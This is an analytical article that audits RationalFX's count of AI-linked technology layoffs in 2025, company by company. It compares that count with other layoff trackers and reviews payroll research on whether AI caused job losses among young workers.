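RationalFX linked 25,700 layoffs to AI at IBM, HP, Salesforce, Duolingo, Workday, OpenText and Autodesk. Only Salesforce's entry matches a number its own management gave for work AI had already taken over. HP's figure is the top of a range for a plan that runs until 2028. RationalFX listed 2,000 layoffs at Duolingo, which had fewer than 2,000 employees.

### IBM's 9,000

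The 9,000 figure very probably comes from news reports in March 2025. The Register, a technology news site, reported that IBM was laying off thousands of people in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *IBM cuts thousands in Cloud Classic, other units* credited The Register with estimating that about 9,000 positions might be at risk. In the part of The Register's story that Slashdot's *IBM Cuts Thousands of Jobs, Cloud Classic Unit Hit Hard* (2025) reproduced, an unnamed source said only that IBM was keeping the numbers private and that the total was "in the thousands".

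The affected staff worked in consulting, sales, internal systems, corporate social responsibility and cloud infrastructure. They included about a quarter of the people at Cloud Classic, IBM's older cloud business. Another unnamed source told The Register that IBM was moving jobs to India "as much as possible", and Tom's Hardware noted that the company had far more openings there than in the United States. Neither account gave AI as the reason. IBM had not issued a formal statement or confirmed a total, according to HR Grapevine (2025).

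IBM confirmed a round of layoffs in November. A spokesperson told ITPro that it would affect a "low single-digit percentage" of IBM's workforce of about 270,000 (*IBM layoffs loom as ‘single-digit percentage’ of global workforce set for cuts*). One percent would be 2,700 people and three percent 8,100. The spokesperson attributed the cuts to IBM's need for people with the right skills. Tech.co's *IBM Lays Off Thousands Globally Amid Fourth-Quarter AI Push* notes that IBM did not officially name AI as a reason. Fortune (2025) still connected the layoffs with AI, reporting that IBM was shifting its focus to software and AI.

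RationalFX does not seem to have added IBM's November round to its AI figure, which rose by 19,656 between 21 October and the end of the year. Amazon's 14,000 layoffs and HP's 6,000, both announced after 21 October, already add up to 20,000, so RationalFX must have removed at least 344 AI-linked layoffs from its October list. To include several thousand more at IBM, it would also have had to remove a similar number elsewhere.

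IBM has said that AI replaced some of its employees, but far fewer than 9,000. Chief executive Arvind Krishna told The Wall Street Journal in May 2025 that AI had taken over the work of several hundred people in human resources (Shibu, 2025, *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO*). IBM's internal AskHR program automated 94% of routine HR tasks, such as providing pay statements. Krishna added that IBM's total employment had gone up because the savings paid for more programmers and salespeople.

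Krishna had forecast a larger number two years earlier. He said AI and automation could easily replace 30% of about 26,000 back-office workers over five years, according to Fortune (2023). That would be about 7,800 jobs, some of which IBM planned to eliminate by not replacing people who left. The forecast covered human resources and similar departments, so it does not explain layoffs in cloud computing and sales.

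IBM therefore confirmed neither the 9,000 figure nor a connection with AI. The company may still have laid off about 9,000 people in 2025, since the March and November rounds could each have affected thousands, but RationalFX's number would then be correct only by chance.

### HP's 6,000

HP (2025) announced its plan on 25 November 2025 with its annual results. It expected to reduce "gross global headcount by approximately 4,000-6,000 employees" by the end of fiscal 2028. HP's financial year ends on 31 October, so the plan covers almost three years, and only about five weeks of that fell in 2025. RationalFX took the top of the range and listed all 6,000 as layoffs made in 2025.

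HP expected most of the plan's savings and costs to come after fiscal 2026. On the company's earnings call the same day (HP, 2025), chief financial officer Karen Parkhill said that about $300 million of the planned $1 billion in yearly savings would come in fiscal 2026. HP also expected to record $250 million of the plan's $650 million in costs by the end of that year.

HP published no schedule for the departures. If 5,000 people, the middle of the range, left evenly over the 36 months from November 2025 to October 2028, about 139 would leave each month, or roughly 280 by the end of 2025. That is probably too high, because HP announced the plan late in November. Even if 300 left in 2025, 5,700 of RationalFX's 6,000 would fall in later years.

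The link with AI is much clearer at HP than at IBM. HP described the whole plan as a way to improve products, customer satisfaction and productivity "through artificial intelligence adoption and enablement". Chief executive Enrique Lores expected the savings to come from product development, customer support and internal operations. This is expected replacement, because HP was describing what AI would let it do over the next three years.

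Lores also gave a reason to save money that had nothing to do with what AI can do in an office. Memory chips made up 15% to 18% of the cost of a typical PC, and their price was rising quickly. He listed faster savings from AI among the ways to protect profits, alongside cheaper suppliers and higher prices. (AI contributed to this problem too. Analysts at Morgan Stanley blamed the price rise on demand from AI data centres, according to Storyboard18.)

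HP did lay off people in 2025 under an older cost-cutting plan. Storyboard18, citing Reuters, put the number at 1,000 to 2,000 in February. These layoffs belong in a count for 2025, but they were not part of the AI plan.

### Salesforce's 4,000

Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, uses its own AI product, Agentforce, to answer customers' questions on its help site. *AI Agents Drive 4,000 Job Cuts in Salesforce Support Division* (Morgan, 2025) quotes chief executive Marc Benioff as saying in a podcast interview that he had reduced his support staff "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000, because I need less heads". He said that Agentforce had handled about 1.5 million conversations with customers and that human staff had handled about as many in the same period, with similar satisfaction scores.

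Benioff was describing the size of a department, but many outlets reported his remarks as 4,000 layoffs. When asked about the remarks, Salesforce told Fox Business that the number of support cases had fallen, so it no longer needed to "actively backfill support engineer roles" (*Salesforce cuts 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO says*). It said it had also moved hundreds of employees to sales, professional services and other departments. Morgan found no filing or press release that confirmed 4,000 layoffs.

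The company's explanation does not account for most of the 4,000. "Hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, so more than 3,000 people, over a third of the original department, must have resigned, retired or been dismissed. If they all left in the first eight months of 2025, after Salesforce put Agentforce on its help site, resignations and retirements alone would have had to run at about 50% a year. That would be very high for software support engineers, so Salesforce probably dismissed some of them. But Benioff did not say when the reduction began, and over a longer period ordinary departures could explain much more of it.

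Analysts asked about the 4,000 support jobs on Salesforce's next earnings call. According to *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025), Benioff answered that it was hard for people "to get their head around what's possible" and then described what Agentforce could do for customers. In April 2026 the company repeated that it had moved hundreds of support engineers and left other roles unfilled. In an article about retraining, Salesforce (2026) reported that Agentforce had handled 2.6 million conversations within a few months and resolved 63% of them. The company again gave no number for dismissals.

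Benioff described larger transfers in July 2025, saying that Salesforce had redeployed thousands of employees and filled 51% of its first-quarter vacancies internally, according to Fortune (2025). Those figures cover the whole company, so they do not show that thousands of support staff found other jobs there.

Benioff's claim that AI does the work also warrants caution. He was advertising a product that Salesforce sells, and a smaller support department helps sell it. A former employee wrote on LinkedIn that Benioff was lying and that the AI was not ready. Other observers noted that ServiceNow, a competitor, had kept its headcount steady although AI handled 75% of its customers' queries. This shows that a company can automate most queries without shrinking its workforce, but it does not contradict Benioff, since two companies can use the same savings differently.

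Salesforce nevertheless comes closest of the ten companies to a case of AI replacing workers, because Benioff named the software, the task and the size of the reduction. The 4,000 figure is best read as the number of jobs that disappeared from one department, and as an upper limit on layoffs.

RationalFX had already counted another 1,000 layoffs at Salesforce early in the year, according to ITEdgeNews (2025). If any of those people worked in support, RationalFX may have counted them twice.

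### Duolingo's 2,000

Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, could not have laid off 2,000 full-time employees, because it had about 830 at the end of 2024, according to its annual report.

Duolingo did connect AI with a loss of paid work. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told staff in a memo that the company would become "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. He did not say how many contractors would lose work. Fortune (2025) reported in August that he was also using "AI fluency" to decide whom to hire and promote, a policy that applies to new and continuing employees.

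RationalFX may have meant contractors, but it called the 2,000 "layoffs" and gave no source for the number. Contractors can lose their livelihood when their work ends, and a study of AI's effects on employment should include those losses. But they don't belong in a count of laid-off employees, especially when nobody has published a figure, so all 2,000 should be removed.

### Workday, OpenText and Autodesk

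Workday, which sells software for personnel and accounting departments, announced in February 2025 that it would cut about 1,750 jobs, or 8.5% of its workforce. Chief executive Carl Eschenbach told employees that the company would prioritize investments such as AI and would keep hiring in selected areas. He did not say that AI had taken over the work of the people leaving, so the entry best fits the funding category.

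RationalFX changed its description of this layoff during the year. In the early-2025 release that ITEdgeNews printed, it listed the 1,750 job cuts among the year's largest layoffs without mentioning AI. In January 2026 it included all 1,750 in a ranking of layoffs "due to AI implementation", according to Africa Eye Report. RationalFX did not explain the change, though it may have learned more about the layoff in the meantime.

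Autodesk, which makes design software for architects and engineers, announced later in February that it would cut 1,350 jobs, about 9% of its staff. The company was reorganising how it sold its products, and chief executive Andrew Anagnost also wanted to move money towards its cloud services and AI. The link to AI is again investment. The sales reorganisation could well have led to many of the same cuts without the AI investment, and Autodesk did not say how many of the 1,350 were due to each.

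RationalFX listed 1,600 layoffs at OpenText, a Canadian company that sells software for managing documents and data, but gave no date, reason or link to a company statement. The entry doesn't show whether OpenText was replacing people with AI, paying for AI or saving money for some other purpose, so it counts only as a tracker's claim that the layoffs were connected to AI.

### Ten entries under three rules

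The ten companies' layoffs can now be counted under three rules:

- **Strict:** the company says that AI now does the work.
- **Middle:** the company gives AI as a reason for the cuts, including a wish to invest more in AI.
- **Wide:** a company, the press or a tracker has published a link between the cuts and AI.

The wide rule is close to the one Lee uses for his list of AI layoffs, except that it also accepts links to AI made by trackers such as RationalFX. The middle rule accepts a company's announcement even if an executive later played down AI's role. This affects Amazon and TCS, whose announcements mentioned AI but whose chief executives denied that it was the reason.

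The second column of numbers excludes cuts planned for after 2025. These are HP's 5,700 cuts and the 4,200 that TCS had planned but not made by December.

| Company | RationalFX's figure | Planned after 2025 | Strict | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14,000 | 0 | 0 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| TCS | 12,000 | 4,200 | 0 | 7,800 | 7,800 |
| Accenture | 11,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11,000 |
| IBM | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
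| HP | 6,000 | 5,700 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Salesforce | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Duolingo | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Workday | 1,750 | 0 | 0 | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| OpenText | 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Autodesk | 1,350 | 0 | 0 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Ten companies | 62,700 | 9,900 | 4,000 | 29,200 | 50,800 |
| Unnamed companies | 7,140 | unknown | 0 | 0 | 7,140 |
| Total | 69,840 | 9,900 | 4,000 | 29,200 | 57,940 |

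Accenture counts as zero under the middle rule because it never said how many of its dismissals were linked to AI. But at Salesforce, Benioff linked the 4,000 to AI.

Removing HP's later cuts and Duolingo's 2,000 also lowers the corrected world total, from 211,536 to 203,836. The strict count is 2% of that total, the middle count 14% and the wide count 28%. The wide share nearly matches RationalFX's 28.5% only because the AI figure and the world total both fell by about 17%.

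A reader can add back the 9,900 later cuts to measure what employers announced in 2025. Duarte (2025), in *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs*, likewise counts multi-year plans in the year they were announced. Adding the cuts back raises the middle count to 39,100 and the wide count to 67,840. The strict count stays at 4,000 because neither HP nor TCS said that AI was already doing the work.

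### The 7,140 at companies RationalFX did not name

RationalFX did not list the companies behind the remaining 7,140 AI-linked layoffs in either January release. Autodesk was tenth with 1,350, so none of the unlisted companies can have had more than that, and there must be at least six of them.

The table includes these 7,140 layoffs only in the wide count, since RationalFX's claim is itself a published link to AI. The seven companies are unnamed, so nobody can check what they said. Smaller companies may explain their layoffs quite differently from Amazon or TCS, so the share that passes each rule among the ten named companies may not apply to them.

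The choice has a limited effect on the result. If all 7,140 passed the strict rule, the strict count would be 11,140, or 16% of RationalFX's published figure. The middle count would be at most 36,340, or 52%.

A layoff at Meta shows why an unnamed entry needs checking. In October 2025 the company cut 600 jobs in its AI division, and IEEE ComSoc's page describes this as part of a wave of layoffs tied to automation and AI. The 600 people worked on AI, but that isn't evidence that AI replaced them. It is unclear whether RationalFX counted them.

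### Verdicts that a reasonable checker could dispute

Amazon and TCS affect the middle count most. Someone who gives more weight to the chief executives' denials than to the announcements would remove both, lowering the count from 29,200 to 7,400. The case for removing TCS is stronger, because Amazon's memo to staff did give AI as a reason to run a leaner company.

Including Accenture's 11,000, by contrast, would raise the middle count to 40,200. Duarte's list includes that figure, and is meant for layoffs where the company or major media "directly named" AI or automation as a driver. The 11,000 is a poor measure of dismissals, but a checker could reasonably keep it if they prefer a poor number to none.

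The strict count depends entirely on Salesforce's 4,000. A checker who counts only dismissals would replace that figure with an unknown smaller number, and one who distrusts Benioff's account of his own product would enter zero. The several hundred people in IBM's human resources department could be added, since Krishna said plainly that AI had taken over their work. However, he did not say when they left, and they do not appear to be part of the March layoffs behind RationalFX's entry.

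Workday and Autodesk matter less, with 3,100 layoffs between them. Both companies wanted to spend more on AI, but software companies gave that reason for almost everything in 2025. A checker who required companies to show that the savings went to AI would leave both out of the middle count.

The wide count covers only companies that RationalFX had already chosen, but others have publicly linked many more layoffs to AI. The Office of Rep. Foushee listed Intel, Microsoft and Verizon among companies with layoffs linked to AI restructuring. Adding the best-supported figures for those three (15,000, 15,000 and 13,000) would bring the wide count to about 101,000, half of the corrected world total. If a single press article or report is enough to attribute a layoff to AI, RationalFX's 69,840 is too low, and the figure is very weak evidence of what AI did.

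## Comparing the total with other counts

RationalFX's total is one of at least four for technology job cuts in 2025, and the highest of them is twice the lowest.

| Count | Total for 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| TrueUp | about 246,000 | Technology companies worldwide |
| RationalFX | 244,851 | Technology companies worldwide |
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | 154,445 | Technology cuts announced by US-based employers |
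| Layoffs.fyi | 122,549, later 124,201 | Technology companies worldwide |

Layoffs.fyi has two totals for 2025 because Lee can add layoffs to a year after it ends. *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (Helhoski, 2026) gives the lower total, which covers 257 companies. TBS's *Global tech companies with the highest layoffs* gives the revised total, which covers 271.

### How Challenger compiles its count

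Employers pay the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas to help the people they dismiss find new jobs. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) describes the firm's monthly report as a count of corporate layoff announcements that draws on state data about mass layoffs. Challenger sorts the cuts by industry, state and the reason the employer gave, and its annual totals go back to 1989.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* (2026) gives a total for each of 30 industries without naming the employers included. It counts retail, warehousing and fintech separately from technology, so the technology total can change by thousands depending on where the firm puts a company like Amazon or Block. Outsiders can't check the total entry by entry, as they can with Layoffs.fyi, which links to its sources.

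Challenger counts planned cuts, some of which take years to carry out. In November 2026 the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts in consumer products that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its head office, led all states with 15,790 cuts. This plan probably accounts for most of both totals. If so, Challenger counted several years of cuts in a single month and assigned them to the state of the head office, much as RationalFX would have.

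Procter & Gamble has factories abroad, so Challenger's count may include some jobs outside the United States. It is still the closest of the four to a count of American cuts, but it is safer to describe those cuts as "announced by US-based employers".

The firm also misses layoffs that nobody announces. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the jobs website Glassdoor, told Fortune (2025) that the firm's totals understate the number of layoffs in the United States.

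### Why TrueUp's total does not confirm RationalFX's

TrueUp's exact total for 2025 is probably 245,953. Index.dev (2026), a company that helps businesses hire engineers, gives that number for 783 layoff events. The number rounds to the 246,000 that CFO Brew credits to TrueUp. RationalFX's total is only 1,102 lower than 245,953.

RationalFX started from TrueUp's list, so the match between their totals is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if the two had worked separately. Suppose TrueUp records 5,000 layoffs at a company that dismissed 3,000 people. If RationalFX copies the entry, both totals will be 2,000 too high but will still match.

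The TrueUp and RationalFX counts differed much more in early 2026 than in 2025. CFO Brew reported that TrueUp had counted more than 135,700 layoffs by mid-May, including nearly 16,000 in May and about 18,600 in April, which leaves about 101,000 for the first quarter. TweakTown reported that RationalFX had counted 78,557 up to 1 April. Oracle, the software company, accounts for about 4,700 of the difference, as TrueUp counted 30,000 layoffs there and RationalFX 25,254. TrueUp may have added other entries after RationalFX stopped counting, but a gap of more than 20,000 suggests that RationalFX does more than copy TrueUp's total, and that the near-perfect match for 2025 was partly luck.

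### Where the gap with Layoffs.fyi comes from

Layoffs.fyi's revised total for 2025 is 120,650 lower than RationalFX's, although both cover the same kind of company. Nine companies account for more than half of the gap.

The Layoffs.fyi figures for these companies come from a ranking by the website Visual Capitalist, as reported in Bursa's *Amazon, Intel, Microsoft top tech giants with the most layoffs* (2026). The ranking lists the 15 companies with the most layoffs between 1 January 2025 and 16 March 2026. Amazon's total of 30,184 includes the 16,000 cuts it announced in January 2026, which leaves 14,184 for 2025. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML is fifteenth with 1,700, so a company missing from the ranking should have no more than that.

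| Company | RationalFX | Layoffs.fyi | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 33,900 | 27,058 | 6,842 |
| Amazon | 19,555 | 14,184 | 5,371 |
| Microsoft | 19,215 | 15,347 | 3,868 |
| Verizon | 15,000 | at most 1,700 | at least 13,300 |
| TCS | 12,000 | at most 1,700 | at least 10,300 |
| Accenture | 11,000 | at most 1,700 | at least 9,300 |
| Panasonic | 10,000 | at most 1,700 | at least 8,300 |
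| IBM | 9,000 | at most 1,700 | at least 7,300 |
| STMicroelectronics | about 5,000 | at most 1,700 | at least 3,300 |
| Nine companies | 134,670 | at most 66,789 | at least 67,881 |

These companies account for at least 56% of the gap. If Layoffs.fyi lists no layoffs for the last six, the share rises to 65%. The rest must come from smaller entries.

Lee's rules explain some of the missing companies. IBM never confirmed 9,000 layoffs, and Accenture's 11,000 is a fall in headcount, which may not have been announced or reported as layoffs. Lee may list both companies without a number. Verizon, a phone company, and TCS, an IT services firm, did announce their cuts, so he presumably does not count them as technology companies.

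TCS is the least certain of the six. The Indian news site Oneindia, in a story that used Layoffs.fyi's data, also mentions 20,000 job losses at TCS, which would have put it third in the ranking, above Microsoft. That number is close to the 19,755 drop in TCS's headcount in one quarter, so Oneindia probably took it from another source.

Layoffs.fyi has the better figure for Microsoft, because its 15,347 is close to the best-supported figure of 15,000. Its Amazon figure of 14,184 comes almost entirely from the October round. RationalFX counted another 5,555 layoffs at Amazon, and had already done so by the end of October, when Business Today (2025) printed the same entry.

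Layoffs.fyi's Intel entry has some of the same faults as RationalFX's. Oneindia earlier reported the entry as 24,000, which is close to the planned fall of 24,500 in Intel's core workforce. Lee seems to have correctly left out Mobileye and the memory business but counted attrition as layoffs. The later figure of 27,058 is 12,058 higher than the best-supported figure of 15,000. Layoffs.fyi also lists 8,000 layoffs at HP, which must include most of a plan that runs until 2028.

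Replacing Intel's entry with 15,000 and removing the 5,700 HP cuts planned for after 2025 would lower Layoffs.fyi's total to about 106,000. The corrected RationalFX total of 203,836 is still almost twice as high. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from which companies and reports each compiler accepts, rather than from errors in the largest companies' figures.

### Whether layoffs rose or fell in 2025

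The counts disagree about the direction of change as well as the size.

| Count | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RationalFX, worldwide | 280,991 | 244,851 | −13% |
| Layoffs.fyi, worldwide | 152,922 | 122,549 | −20% |
| Challenger, technology | 133,988 | 154,445 | +15% |
| RationalFX, companies based in the US | 157,950 | 170,630 | +8% |

Differences in geographic coverage explain part of the disagreement, because RationalFX's American total rose, as Challenger's did. But correcting the entries for Intel, Microsoft and Verizon removes that rise, so Challenger's count is the main evidence that American technology companies cut more jobs in 2025.

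Another possible reason is that fewer small companies cut jobs, or that fewer of their cuts reached the press. The number of companies on Layoffs.fyi's list fell from 551 to 257, while the average number of layoffs per company rose from about 280 to about 480. Challenger draws on state data about mass layoffs, so it may have missed many small cuts in both years, and a drop in their number would have little effect on its total. This could explain some of the difference, but nobody has published the two lists side by side.

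Anyone who takes 2024 from one count and 2025 from another can produce almost any trend. Gulf News' *180K job cuts* (2025) reported RationalFX's 180,094 layoffs up to 1 October 2025 and set them beside "2024's 152,000 cuts". The 2024 number matches Layoffs.fyi's. A reader would conclude that 2025 had already passed the previous year by 18%, when by RationalFX's own count it had reached only 64% of the 2024 total. (The article also gives the pace as about 489 jobs a day. Dividing 180,094 by the 274 days from January to 1 October gives 657.)

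### The two AI figures for 2025

RationalFX linked 69,840 technology layoffs worldwide to AI and automation, while Challenger attributed 54,836 layoffs by US-based employers in all industries to AI. It looks odd that Challenger's figure is lower, since it covers every industry.

RationalFX's figure of 69,840 falls below Challenger's total once foreign companies are removed. TCS, Accenture and OpenText, which have their head offices outside the United States, account for 24,600 of those layoffs, leaving 45,240. That number would be lower still if some of the unnamed companies, which account for 7,140 layoffs, were also foreign.

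Challenger and RationalFX may have counted different layoffs. Challenger could include Microsoft's July cuts, which RationalFX left out, and exclude IBM's, which IBM never attributed to AI.

The AI shares are even less comparable. AI accounts for 28.5% of RationalFX's total and 4.5% of Challenger's, but Challenger's total of 1,206,374 includes 308,167 government cuts, mostly from the federal government. Without them, AI's share is 6%. Challenger's year-end report does not show how many of the 54,836 cuts attributed to AI were at technology companies. If all of them were, AI would account for 36% of Challenger's technology cuts, so that is the maximum.

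### The counts for 2026

| Count | Latest figure for 2026 | The same count for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger, technology | 178,450 through November | 153,536 through November |
| TrueUp | 196,349 by 23 October | about 246,000 for the full year |
| Layoffs.fyi | 123,305 by early September | 124,201 for the full year |
| RationalFX | 78,557 by 1 April | 244,851 for the full year |

Only Challenger's row compares the same months of each year, and it shows a rise of 16%. The increase over 2025 was larger in the first quarter, when technology companies announced 52,050 cuts, 40% more than a year earlier, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Leads All Reasons For U.S. Job Cuts In March, Report Says* (2026). In November they announced 6,949 cuts, 44% fewer than in November 2025.

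Technology cuts rose, but job cuts across all industries fell 41% to 692,510 through November. Government cuts fell 92%, and retail and warehousing cuts each fell 77%. A headline about a steep fall in "US layoffs" in 2026 may therefore not reflect the rise in technology cuts.

TrueUp's count suggests that tech layoffs in 2026 ran at about the same daily rate as in 2025. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) reported a total of 196,349 by late October, or 663 a day, compared with 674 a day in 2025. TrueUp had recorded nearly 120,000 of these by the end of April, or about 1,000 a day, but the rate then fell to about 435 a day. Projecting the rate through April over the full year would have given about 364,000 layoffs.

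Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026) reported that Layoffs.fyi had counted 123,305 layoffs at 289 companies by early September. That exceeded the tracker's original 2025 total of 122,549, but the headline was premature because the revised 2025 total was 896 higher than the 2026 count. It has almost certainly passed the revised total since then.

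Monthly figures can also be misleading because compilers record the same announcement at different times. From March to April, TrueUp's count fell from almost 50,000 to about 18,600, while Challenger's technology count rose from 18,720 to 33,361. CFO Brew attributed most of TrueUp's March total to Oracle, but Helhoski dated the Oracle layoffs to 6 April. If Challenger also counted them in April, Oracle alone could explain why the two counts moved in opposite directions.

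In February, RationalFX said 2026 was on track to pass the 2025 total, according to TechNode Global (2026). Its first-quarter count was also well above the 2025 pace, but Oracle and Amazon accounted for more than half of that count. TrueUp's layoff count slowed after April, which makes it less certain that 2026 will pass the 2025 total, though only a later RationalFX count could show whether it does.

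IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026), from August, reports 163,427 layoffs worldwide, with AI a factor in 91,215. Another website, TradingPlatforms, compiled that total, so it should not be used with RationalFX's earlier 78,557 to measure growth in layoffs. Comparing the two would suggest that layoffs had more than doubled in four months, when some of the difference may come from the change of compiler.

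### RationalFX's forecasts for 2026

In the January releases, RationalFX predicted that job cuts would continue through at least the first quarter of 2026 and that AI-related layoffs would likely intensify during the year.

The prediction about the first quarter was correct. RationalFX counted 78,557 layoffs, 28% more than its quarterly average for 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026) reports that Challenger's technology total was the highest for a first quarter since 2023. However, RationalFX gave no number in its prediction, so almost any quarter with layoffs would have confirmed it.

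The AI forecast was riskier, but by RationalFX's own count it soon came true. By 1 April 2026, RationalFX had recorded 37,638 AI-linked layoffs that year, which was 48% of all the layoffs it had counted in 2026 and more than half its AI-linked total for 2025.

Most of the increase came from Oracle. Newswav's *Tech layoffs top 45,000 in early 2026* (2026) reported that in early March RationalFX had linked only 9,238 of more than 45,000 layoffs to AI. RationalFX then added 25,254 layoffs at Oracle and attributed all of them to AI. Those layoffs account for 89% of the rise in AI-linked layoffs over the rest of the month. Helhoski wrote that Oracle made the cuts to fund its AI infrastructure. Without Oracle, AI's share of the first-quarter total would be 23%, lower than the 28.5% for 2025.

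That comparison is unfair to the forecast in one respect, because RationalFX treated Amazon differently in the two years. It linked all 14,000 of Amazon's October 2025 cuts to AI. It cannot have linked all 16,000 of the January 2026 cuts, since only 12,384 AI-linked layoffs remain after subtracting Oracle's, even though Amazon had presented the January round partly as the completion of the October reorganisation. Leaving Amazon out of both years, and Oracle out of 2026, gives an AI share of 25% for 2025 and 33% for the first quarter of 2026. On that basis the share still rose, but by much less than RationalFX's headline figures suggest.

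Challenger provides a better test because it has its own records and a stated rule. Employers cited AI for 71,825 cuts from 2023 through 2025 and for another 27,645 in the first quarter of 2026, about half as many as in all of 2025. By the end of November, the 2026 figure had reached 142,393 across all industries, 2.6 times the total for 2025. AI's share of cuts outside government rose from 6% in 2025 to 21% in 2026.

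RationalFX was therefore right that more layoffs would be attributed to AI. However, Cohen told Business Today in October 2025 that AI was unlikely to be replacing employees "on a massive scale". In the first-quarter release, which IT Edge News printed, he said automated systems were in many cases "still far from ready to replace" human labour.

### Choosing a count to cite

1. **Decide which employers the claim is about.** For US-based employers, cite Challenger. For technology companies worldwide, give a range, with Layoffs.fyi at the low end and TrueUp at the high end. RationalFX is useful here only for its breakdown by country of headquarters.
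2. **For a change over time, take both figures from the same count and the same months.** Challenger's monthly reports include the comparison with the previous year. A partial year from a tracker does not show a fall just because it is below last year's full total.
3. **For one company, use its own announcement or accounts.** Layoffs.fyi's links are a quick way to find the announcement. None of the four totals is a substitute, as the different Intel entries show.
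4. **For AI, cite Challenger and write that employers attributed the cuts to AI.** For companies worldwide, Lee's AI list is the alternative, though it also accepts attributions made only by the press.
5. **Name the compiler and give the date of the count.** Trackers revise past years, and two articles can correctly quote different totals for 2025.

According to Challenger, US-based technology employers announced 178,450 job cuts from January to November 2026, 16% more than in the same months of 2025. These figures don't show that technology layoffs rose worldwide. Layoffs.fyi's count points to a global rise, but TrueUp's daily average was about 2% lower than in 2025.

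## Testing whether AI caused the cuts

In the January release that ITEdgeNews printed, Cohen called the adoption of automation and AI "the dominant force" behind the 2025 job cuts. RationalFX linked only 28.5% of the layoffs to AI, and that share mostly reflects what companies and journalists said about the layoffs. To show that AI caused the cuts, somebody would have to estimate how many people the same companies would have employed without AI.

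### What a causal claim needs

The quantity to estimate is a difference:

effect of AI on jobs = jobs that exist − jobs that would have existed without AI

To test whether AI caused the cuts, researchers compare employment in payroll records with what it would have been without AI. Nobody can observe the latter, so they estimate it from workers or companies that AI should have affected less. If something else also affected these workers or companies differently from the more exposed ones, researchers will mistake its effect for AI's.

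"Without AI" is also ambiguous. A company that dismisses people to pay for data centres would probably have kept them if nobody had invented chatbots, so AI caused the cut in a broad sense, but not in the narrower sense of replacing workers. Cohen did not specify which sense he meant. The broad effect is harder to total, because the AI boom brought some technology companies new business, and they might have cut more jobs without it.

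Several other causes could explain the same layoffs. Higher interest rates make it more expensive to finance a company that loses money, and tariffs raise the price of imported hardware. Many technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been reversing that growth. Cohen himself listed interest rates and trade restrictions among the pressures on business in 2025. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that over-hiring, tariffs and suitability for remote work may all be correlated with how exposed a job is to AI. If a startup used cheap financing to hire a remote programmer in 2021 and dismissed them in 2025, interest rates, over-hiring and AI would each be a plausible reason.

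### Payroll records of jobs more and less exposed to AI

The most detailed attempt to separate these causes is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by three Stanford researchers (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time US employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could take over, divided them into five groups, and compared the groups' employment growth since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

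They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The difference was much larger for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If each set had started with 100 young workers, there would now be 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the rest:

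89 ÷ 110 = 0.81

Young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

The 19% is an effect of AI only if exposed and unexposed jobs would have grown at the same rate without it. To test this, the researchers compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other differences between them. The table shows their estimates for workers aged 22 to 25 at companies with records going back to 2018.

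| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference, but adjusting for education halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, so the data no longer rule out a gap of zero. The effect of adjusting for education is hard to interpret. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, or AI may have hurt them because it is good at the kind of work graduates do. The researchers found a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree, which makes education a less convincing alternative explanation.

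The timing also makes it hard to tell whether AI caused the cuts. According to Brookings, Iscenko and Millet found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI began falling behind in 2022, before ChatGPT, and thought rising interest rates fitted the dates better. Frank and colleagues found much the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the divergence began earlier, particularly around the pandemic, but reply that exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This is a good answer to the interest-rate explanation, but it does not prove that AI was responsible, and they do not claim that it does.

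*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the update, adds that the gap is larger in the researchers' ADP sample than in national surveys. Estimates that account for each company's overall hiring also became more sensitive to the researchers' choices after they improved their data.

The gap arose because companies hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, rather than parting with more of them. Young workers left their jobs less often than before, and this decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. The strongest evidence of an AI effect therefore concerns people who were never hired, whom RationalFX's layoff count could not include.

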